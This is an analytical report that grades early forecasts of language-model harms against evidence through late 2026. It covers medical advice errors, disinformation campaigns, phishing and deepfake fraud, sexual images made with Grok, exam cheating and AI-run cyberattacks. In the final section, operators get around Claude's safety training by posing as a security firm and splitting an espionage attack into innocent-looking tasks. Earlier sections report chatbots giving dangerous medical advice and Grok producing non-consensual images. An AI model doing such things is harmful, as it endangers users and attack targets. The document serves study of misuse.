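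The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. High scores on medical exam questions would not prove that, because neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly the participants would do with the 2024 models.

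Outside experiments, few injuries are well documented. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, and doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They published the case in a medical journal in August 2025 but could not verify what ChatGPT had told him, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

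The other evidence comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule on which she reduced her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death.

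Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. Nobody has a reliable count of the injuries chatbots have contributed to or prevented. With that many users, they have very likely contributed to more than these three. They have probably prevented some too, since reports of patients finding the right diagnosis with a chatbot are now common.

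### Do people check less as accuracy rises?

Weidinger and colleagues introduced their argument about the 99% model with the word "arguably". In 2022 they argued more mildly that better answers on some tasks may lead users to believe false answers on others.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument requires. If a check catches every error, then:

errors people act on = questions asked × error rate × share of answers left unchecked

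Suppose people ask 1,000 questions of a model that is right half the time, and check 98% of its answers. They act on 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10 errors. If they ask 1,000 questions of a model that is right 99% of the time and check none of its answers, they also act on 10 errors. The more accurate model does more harm only if people ask it more questions or more serious ones, or if users of the less accurate model check more than 98% of its answers.

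People would surely ask a more accurate chatbot more questions, since hardly anyone would keep using one that was wrong half the time. But people use any product more when it becomes more useful, and the benefits also grow with use. The argument is a reason to worry about better models only if people become careless faster than errors become rare.

The court cases are inconclusive on this point. About 90% of the decisions counted by the end of 2025 came from that year, when models were better than in 2023, as we would expect if the argument were right. But growing use alone would also produce this pattern, and the apparent fall in 2026 is evidence against the argument. The cases do show that some people are careless even when the danger is well known and checking is easy. In November 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior British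 prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during a web search. *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that such filings continue despite court orders and training courses for lawyers.

The medical experiment suggests nearly the opposite problem. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' answers included one. Many participants would have done better to trust the chatbot more, if they had known which of its suggestions to trust. Two seem to have judged it by its manner, and one explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a bad guide if false answers sound as confident as true ones. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company,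 is not much reassured by falling error rates, because developers train these systems for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

The evidence from courts and from Bean and colleagues shows that people are bad at telling good answers from bad ones, but not that they get worse at it as models improve. The 99% argument therefore remains plausible but unproven. A proper test would give models of different accuracy to similar groups of people and count how many errors each group caught.

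### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. |
| How did they label it? | Observed, though they labelled overreliance "anticipated". |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes. The evidence is strong for courts and science, and thinner for medical injuries. |
| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Partly. They explained the errors well, but did not foresee invented precedents in court or how much would go wrong between a capable model and a patient. |
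| Was its weight right? | About right. They treated it at length and as a lasting problem, and it has lasted. |

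## Disinformation campaigns

Researchers in 2021 expected people to use language models to mislead others deliberately, above all in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

### What forecasters expected

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues thought that language models might make disinformation cheaper to produce. A propagandist could have a model write hundreds of versions of a message and then pick the best. The same method could fill a website with comments from invented people, creating a false "majority opinion". The researchers called this arguably the biggest disinformation risk from language models. In 2017, automated submissions produced without a large model had already swamped a US public consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

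They also thought propaganda might become interactive and personal, whereas most propagandists at the time wrote a small amount of fixed content and hoped it would spread. They feared that, in the long run, people would become more polarised and have less knowledge in common. But they were unsure whether propagandists had enough reason to invest in language models when simpler methods were available.

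They relabelled the risk "observed" in 2022 based on demonstrations, not real campaigns. For instance, the student's fake GPT-3 blog post had reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it.

### Would people stay cheaper?

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that GPT-3 would help people who work on disinformation campaigns write far more, without replacing all of them. The researchers had free access to GPT-3 and tested it on six tasks common in such campaigns. It excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a chosen slant, and it easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. The researchers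 advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure, because it would be so hard to work out who or what wrote a text.

Some participants in the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised thought that paying people to write disinformation might remain cheaper than using language models. One participant doubted that the danger was large, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had already made the public more wary.

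Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on the dispute. News reports about Russian propaganda companies suggested wages of about $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of 44 cents a post. A model could write a post for about a cent. Usually, though, someone would have to check the drafts and throw some away. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster that person can check a draft than write a post, c the cost of generating a draft, and p the share of drafts good enough to use. The model saves money if

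(w / αL + c) / p < w / L

Suppose a worker earns $4 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. If a language model generates drafts for 1 cent each and the worker can check them five times as fast as writing posts, checking adds 8 cents per draft. If half of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 18 cents, a saving of 55%.

Musser estimated that a model would start to save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. So those who expected machines to be cheaper were probably right about the writing. But a campaign also needs convincing accounts and a way to reach an audience, and these can cost more than the text. If writing is a fifth of the budget, cutting its cost by 70% reduces the total by only 14%.

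### A more detailed forecast, and an early check

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues drew on a workshop of 30 experts that OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory held in October 2021. They expected language models to make influence campaigns less expensive, which would attract more propagandists, of more kinds, and help marketing firms that run campaigns for hire. They thought AI companies would probably give these firms access to the models because the firms also do legitimate work.

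They also expected campaigns to grow. Old methods, such as trying out a message on one platform before spreading it on others, would become cheaper, and chatbots that argue with people one at a time might be a new tactic. Foreign propagandists would write more convincingly for audiences whose language and culture they knew poorly. Platforms would find campaigns harder to spot, because they had often caught earlier ones through copied and pasted text, and a model can word every post differently.

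One experiment came close to testing the forecast that language models could create a false majority opinion. Researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others.

Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but unsure how propagandists would use them. They also left open when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, although ChatGPT had appeared about two months before they published.

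In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had prepared for misleading political content and malicious code, but had not expected so much spam promoting dubious medical products or so much role-playing of racist fantasies.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had used long, misleading articles written by hand. A trial showed that the limits did little to prevent violations of the company's rules. Staff came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

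This was a useful check, but it is weak evidence that propagandists had no interest in GPT-3. Until shortly before OpenAI published these lessons, customers had to join a waiting list, which made GPT-3 unattractive for covert operations. OpenAI also could count only the misuse it noticed.

### How propagandists used language models

Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly reported on influence operations it found among its users. It rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 3 campaign is active on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, while a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. Few campaigns have rated above Category 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026).

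Propagandists use language models, but they have often struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. The campaign's instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. The operators were trying to fake popular support, much as Weidinger and colleagues had predicted, but most of their comments were replies to their own articles. A typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

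A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI, which seems right, though six tweets is a tiny sample.

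Some propagandists copied existing articles instead of generating them with a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that Russian ChatGPT users promoted with social media posts. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration was attributed to a food scientist. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

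AI also did not remove the need for workers. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but judging by later reports, the campaign seems to have gone ahead without it. Other accounts, probably also from China, used ChatGPT for more routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions code for logging in to social media accounts automatically and help with formatting worksheets.

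*Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) found clearer gains at a Russia-linked website. After its operators adopted AI tools, they published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators might have expanded anyway, but the study is the best evidence that at least one working propaganda outlet made the predicted savings.

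### The campaigns that reached further

In October 2026 OpenAI rated one operation a 5 and another a 4. The first, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", came from Russia and aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators apparently controlled a think tank there, whose employees produced most of the operation's original content without knowing that they were working for Russians.

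The group also spread fake audio. In one clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. CyberScoop treats such denials as a sign that a story has reached a large audience, but during protests a government might deny a rumour about the water supply long before most people have heard it.

The other operation, from Iran, invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets. Many of the articles attracted few comments or reactions. A Russian operation had earlier used a similar method in Africa. Its commentator, "Dr Manuel Godsin", had 53 articles to his name and supposedly a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but the university's library has no record of him. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg.

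The stories these campaigns planted in real publications seemed to reach more people than their fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This makes OpenAI's original worry about long articles look more justified than it did in 2022. The Russian operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI learned what they had been doing partly from these reports.

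### Elections and political advertising

Much of the public fear concerned elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every case that *Wired* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive voters in half of the cases. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They argued that people's demand for misleading stories matters more than the supply. DeepMind's lists did not cover deepfakes, but the argument about cost also applies to text, since making false text cheaper changes little if it was already cheap.

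By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Many of these ads were not disinformation. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to inventing a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them lacked an AI disclosure.

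Forecasters had focused mostly on hidden operators with fake accounts. Here, domestic political groups reached an audience by buying advertising space in the usual way. The spending figures don't show whether the ads changed any votes.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Language models can change opinions in experiments. Buchanan and colleagues ran a survey for CSET in which people read five short messages about sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans. The share who opposed sanctions doubled.

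In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of how persuasive language models are, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would raise a shift in opinion of 8 points on a 100-point scale to about 12. Personalising the argument mattered less, which counts against one of the main fears of 2021. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

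These results come from participants who had agreed to read the messages or talk to the chatbot. A propagandist has to find an audience first and hold its interest against everything else on the screen, so the experiments can't be used to estimate the effect of a campaign whose posts get nine reactions. OpenAI's reports include no measurements of whether the operations they describe changed opinions or votes.

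### Was the fear exaggerated?

The table compares the predictions by Goldstein and colleagues with the evidence above. The assessments are editorial judgements.

| Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Some unusual ones, such as Rudnev's defenders, but no reliable count |
| A larger role for firms that work for hire | Some support: a hired operator in Pakistan worked for Rudnev's defenders, and the Iranian operation looked commercial |
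| Larger campaigns | Yes, at the website that Wack and colleagues studied |
| Cheaper versions of old methods | Yes, including translation, editing and office work |
| New tactics, such as personal chatbots | Little sign of them in propaganda, though romance scammers used one |
| More persuasive messages | Yes in experiments, unproven in campaigns |
| Campaigns that are harder to discover | Mixed |

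Language models can make disinformation campaigns harder to detect by avoiding repeated wording, but they leave other traces. Some operators asked ChatGPT not to use em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. One article on a Ghanaian news site contained a garbled sentence because its dashes had been removed before publication. The company that runs the model can also read what operators type into it, which is a more serious problem for them.

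People who think the fear was exaggerated can point to the low ratings, the copied articles and the 57 views. They would say that disinformation campaigns were never short of text, so producing more of it could not achieve much.

One reply is that OpenAI sees only part of the problem. It can't watch people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, and its investigators are more likely to catch careless operators than careful ones. A campaign that succeeded in faking a majority opinion would also be hard to recognise, because the result would look like real public opinion. Another is that people may gradually stop trusting comments, reviews and news sites, with no single campaign as the obvious cause.

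Both replies are reasonable, but someone could make them equally well if language models had no effect on public opinion. They justify keeping the question open but don't show that the predicted harm occurred. The rise to ratings of 4 and 5 in 2026 is better evidence that the problem is growing, although much of that rise was due to planted stories, unwitting employees and fake audio.

Warnings may also have prevented a worse outcome, since OpenAI took the risk seriously and bans the accounts it catches. The more likely explanation is that most propagandists still lack an audience. Musser found that monitoring does little to raise propagandists' costs when they can switch to an open model, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. If OpenAI's controls had been the main obstacle, we would expect many more successful campaigns from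 people using other models. Nobody has documented such an increase, though those campaigns would be harder to trace.

### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. Fake audio, images and video were out of scope. |
| How did they label it? | Anticipated in 2021 and observed in 2022. |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes. Propagandists used language models widely and a few campaigns reached the mainstream media, but no one has shown a large effect on public opinion. |
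| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Partly. Cheaper text and fake comments appeared as predicted. Personalised propaganda hardly did, and the campaigns that reached furthest relied on real publications and, in one case, unwitting staff. |
| Was its weight right? | Somewhat over-weighted so far, because forecasters paid more attention to the cost of writing than to the difficulty of reaching people. |

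## Fraud, impersonation and fake sexual images

Persuasive, personal text should matter more in fraud than in propaganda, because a swindler can make money from one person who believes a message, while a propagandist needs a large audience. DeepMind's researchers nonetheless gave fraud less attention. When they relabelled disinformation "observed" in 2022, they left fraud as "anticipated" and cut their discussion of it to a single paragraph.

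### The forecast: scams made of text

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make scam emails more effective, because a model could write a different one for each victim. In their invented example, a model poses as a relative who is organising a birthday present, in order to get the victim's bank details. They did not expect scam emails to become cheaper to send, since sending them already cost almost nothing.

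The forecasts also predicted that models would keep scam conversations going. In 2021 most scams opened with an automated message, and a person took over once the victim replied. A model that handled the first few replies could pick out the most gullible people and save the scammer time. Finally, a criminal could train a model on someone's old messages to imitate that person, then use it to ask their relatives or colleagues for money.

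Exam cheating got one sentence in each version of the list, as another way to pass off a model's writing as a person's own.

### How much money scammers take with AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the losses.

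| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
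| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share of losses from scams that used AI is probably higher. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. A victim cannot tell from a well-written email whether a person or AI wrote it. On the other hand, some victims may have mentioned AI only because a fraudster promised them profits from an "AI trading" scheme.

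Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would not show how much AI added to the losses. Suppose AI raises the share of targets who fall for a scam from 4% to 10%. AI then accounts for six of every ten victims, and the other four would have lost their money anyway.

The rise in total losses is also weak evidence that AI has increased fraud, because losses grew faster before ChatGPT appeared than after. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost all of it before its release, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years.

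Other official figures have the same limitation. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* says that most victims don't report their losses to the agency, which estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can calculate AI's share by subtraction.

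British figures for the first half of 2026 are more suggestive of an effect from AI. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 22% to £316 million, while losses from payments they had not authorised fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). We would expect this pattern if AI mainly makes criminals more persuasive, but also if banks had become better at blocking stolen cards. The figures do not separate the two.

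### Do AI-written emails fool more people?

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI, unlike figures on fraud losses. Several have tested phishing emails, which try to get people to click on a harmful link. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the email to one person.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of their recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote without help, and 56% for AI emails with some human editing. With only about 25 people per group, the experiment can't show whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts, but AI clearly beat the ordinary scams.

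A much larger trial found a smaller effect. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) started with a list of about 7,700 email addresses at a university. A program searched the web for each address and read the first five results. Language models then profiled the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. The researchers sent these emails as part of the university's security training, a week or more after warning staff to expect a test.

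| Type of email | Number sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Same email to everyone, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Same email to everyone, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

AI made almost no difference to the generic emails. The gain came from personalisation, as Weidinger and colleagues had predicted. But some of the gain may reflect differences between recipients, because only people with information about them online could get a personalised email. Click rates for the generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups with different amounts of online information.

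Human writers still got far more clicks per email, but they took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, or about half an hour per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. A criminal might still write by hand to reach one finance director, but would use AI to get any password from a large organisation.

Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware, so a better model might narrow the gap. People with the most material about them online were less likely to click, partly because the models turned rich profiles into vaguer emails. The researchers had arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, but when they tested the filter separately, it flagged only one of 3,949. They measured clicks, and a click alone does not mean that money was stolen.

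### Romance scams and the price of labour

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, almost entirely by text.

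The researchers also tested whether a model could do that work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The AI made typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of them and the human partners with 18%.

The result is striking, but it is weak evidence that AI would outperform real scammers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. They also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

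The interviews are more informative about actual crime. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied the reply, or had ChatGPT translate or polish a rough draft. But nobody reported a scam that ran without people. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model, and senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim sends money.

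Weidinger and colleagues were right that models would help keep conversations going and that criminals would use them to find promising victims. They did not consider that forced labour might be cheap enough to compete with language models.

### A video call with a fake chief executive

The best-known impersonations of recent years imitated people's faces and voices, which the 2021 and 2022 lists did not cover. An attempted scam in Singapore shows how this works.

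On 24 March 2025 someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company sent its finance director a WhatsApp message, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). The message invited the director to a video conference about restructuring the firm's regional business. A supposed lawyer said the project was important and asked the director to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which gave the director a reason not to check with colleagues.

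The next day the director joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and other company officials, and was told to transfer more than US$499,000. The money went to an account in Singapore, and most of it then moved to Hong Kong. The director became suspicious only when the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, according to HRD's *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after deepfake video scam*. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced the first payment and froze it on 28 March.

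A similar scam in 2026, this time using fakes of senior government officials, cost its victim S$4.9 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026). The technology was not especially good. The speakers' lips did not match their words, and all the sound came from one Zoom account, so investigators concluded that the scammers had recorded the speech in advance. Again, a fake lawyer followed up in private.

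The forecast described criminals who pose as a colleague to ask for money by copying the colleague's writing style. A company that responded by training its staff to spot odd phrasing would have been poorly prepared for a faked video of a colleague. Requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number would have worked against both.

### Fake sexual images

Financial losses are a poor measure of sexual abuse. In 2025 the FBI recorded 214 complaints that mentioned AI and involved crimes against children, with total losses of $9,866.

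The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, has better evidence. It identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Analysts looking harder could explain part of this increase, but hardly all of a rise of more than 200-fold. Some offenders adapt freely available models using pictures of real victims, so a child whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new material.

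Adults became targets on a large scale around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its count included pictures of people in swimwear, and some of the images may not show real people, so the number of victims is unknown.

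Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature. Britain also brought into force a law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent, where earlier laws had mostly dealt with sharing them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and given platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

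### Was it a mistake to leave out images?

Weidinger and colleagues had a good reason to limit their scope. They were studying systems that produced text, and they wrote in 2021 that models combining language with vision needed separate risk assessments. They referred readers to Bommasani and colleagues, who did discuss deepfakes made to harass people.

But the harm was foreseeable. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. OpenAI presented DALL-E, which generated pictures from text, in January 2021, while the DeepMind team was still working on its list. By the time the revised list appeared in June 2022, OpenAI had announced a much better successor to DALL-E. Two months later anyone could download Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and remove its safeguards.

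Limiting the forecasts to text was reasonable in 2021 and harder to defend in 2022, but a stated limit does not count as a miss. Anyone who used a list about text as a guide to all generative AI was mistaken, since more than half of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied involved images, video or audio. The limit also made sense only if text and image systems remained separate products, and Grok's users requested images by typing to a chatbot.

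### Exam cheating

Students took up language models faster than criminals did. In a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of this use was not clearly cheating, since students often asked for explanations or summaries, which many universities allow. But 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

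Universities catch few of them. The *Guardian* asked British universities for their records and found almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or about five for every 1,000 students. The survey and the records cover different years and define misuse differently, but those differences can't explain such a wide gap. One likely reason is that markers miss AI-written work. In an earlier study, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to the university's own online exams, and markers failed to flag 94% of them.

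Weidinger and colleagues correctly named cheating on homework as a harm but did not suggest that it would become one of the most common uses of language models that institutions object to. A teacher would probably have put it near the top of the list, but they reviewed research on fraud, propaganda and surveillance, which may explain why they did not.

### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

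| Question | Fraud and impersonation | Fake sexual images | Exam cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions, but only by text. Faked voices and video were out of scope. | No. They were out of scope. | Yes, in one sentence. |
| How did they label it? | Anticipated. | No label. | Anticipated, as part of fraud. |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes, though nobody knows how much AI added to losses. | Yes, on a very large scale. | Yes, and it is widespread. |
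| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Largely for personalised emails and help with conversations. The prominent impersonations copied faces and voices, not writing style. | Not applicable. | Yes, as far as one sentence can predict it. |
| Was its weight right? | Under-weighted, especially compared with disinformation. | Not applicable. | Badly under-weighted. |

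## Cyberattacks written with AI help

Weidinger and colleagues expected criminals to use language models to write malware, which is software designed to damage computers, spy on people or steal from them. This forecast is among the shortest in both versions of their list, and for about three years little of what it predicted seemed to happen. By late 2026, several governments were warning about attacks carried out mostly by AI agents.

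### The forecast: cheaper malware

In 2021 a person usually had to correct a language model's code before it ran properly. Weidinger and colleagues thought future coding tools might write simple working programs with less correction. People could then use the tools to write malware or software for autonomous weapons. In their invented example, a user asks for a program to break into the Panama Canal Authority's computers, and the model supplies code that works or nearly works.

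The forecast's evidence came from a single coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot's creators had suggested that such tools might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which changes its own features to avoid detection. This works because security software often recognises malware by known features.

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues kept the "anticipated" label and cut the entry to two sentences. One repeats the point about polymorphic malware, and the other covers the risk that fake threat reports could distract security specialists from real ones. They dropped the expectation that coding tools would need less and less human correction, which turned out to be the most accurate part of the 2021 entry.

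Neither entry mentions that a model might find flaws in software or carry out an attack itself. The 2021 report does say that malicious uses may require people to build an agent or another technology around a language model, but it does not describe an agent that breaks into computers.

### 2023 and 2024: research and short scripts

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, which makes this forecast easier to grade.

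A month later, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models to look up information, translate documents, fix errors in code and write short scripts. OpenAI thought its models gave the groups little they could not get from other tools, and Microsoft had not seen any especially new kind of attack. No public statistics from 2023 or 2024 clearly showed that AI had increased the number of break-ins.

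### 2025: an agent runs most of an attack

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported the first well-documented change in how attackers used AI. In June 2025 it found an attacker using Claude during break-ins, but people still directed the work closely. Three months later it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had handed much more of the work to Claude.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude Code explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one typical sequence, Claude Code worked for one to four hours and a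 person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. To get around Claude's safety training, the operators pretended to work for security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

The group wrote little malware and relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools that security professionals use for testing. Most of its own programming connected those tools to Claude. A company that had responded to the 2021 forecast by looking for new malicious programs would have been poorly prepared for this attack.

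Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's hallucinations helped the intended victims. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results. The 80–90% figure shows how much labour the group saved. Anthropic does not estimate how many targets a human team would have breached in the same time, so readers cannot work out from that figure how much harm AI added.

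### Writing malware or running the attack?

Criminals did use language models to write malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

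Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The Chinese espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in having an agent that could link the techniques together and choose the next step.

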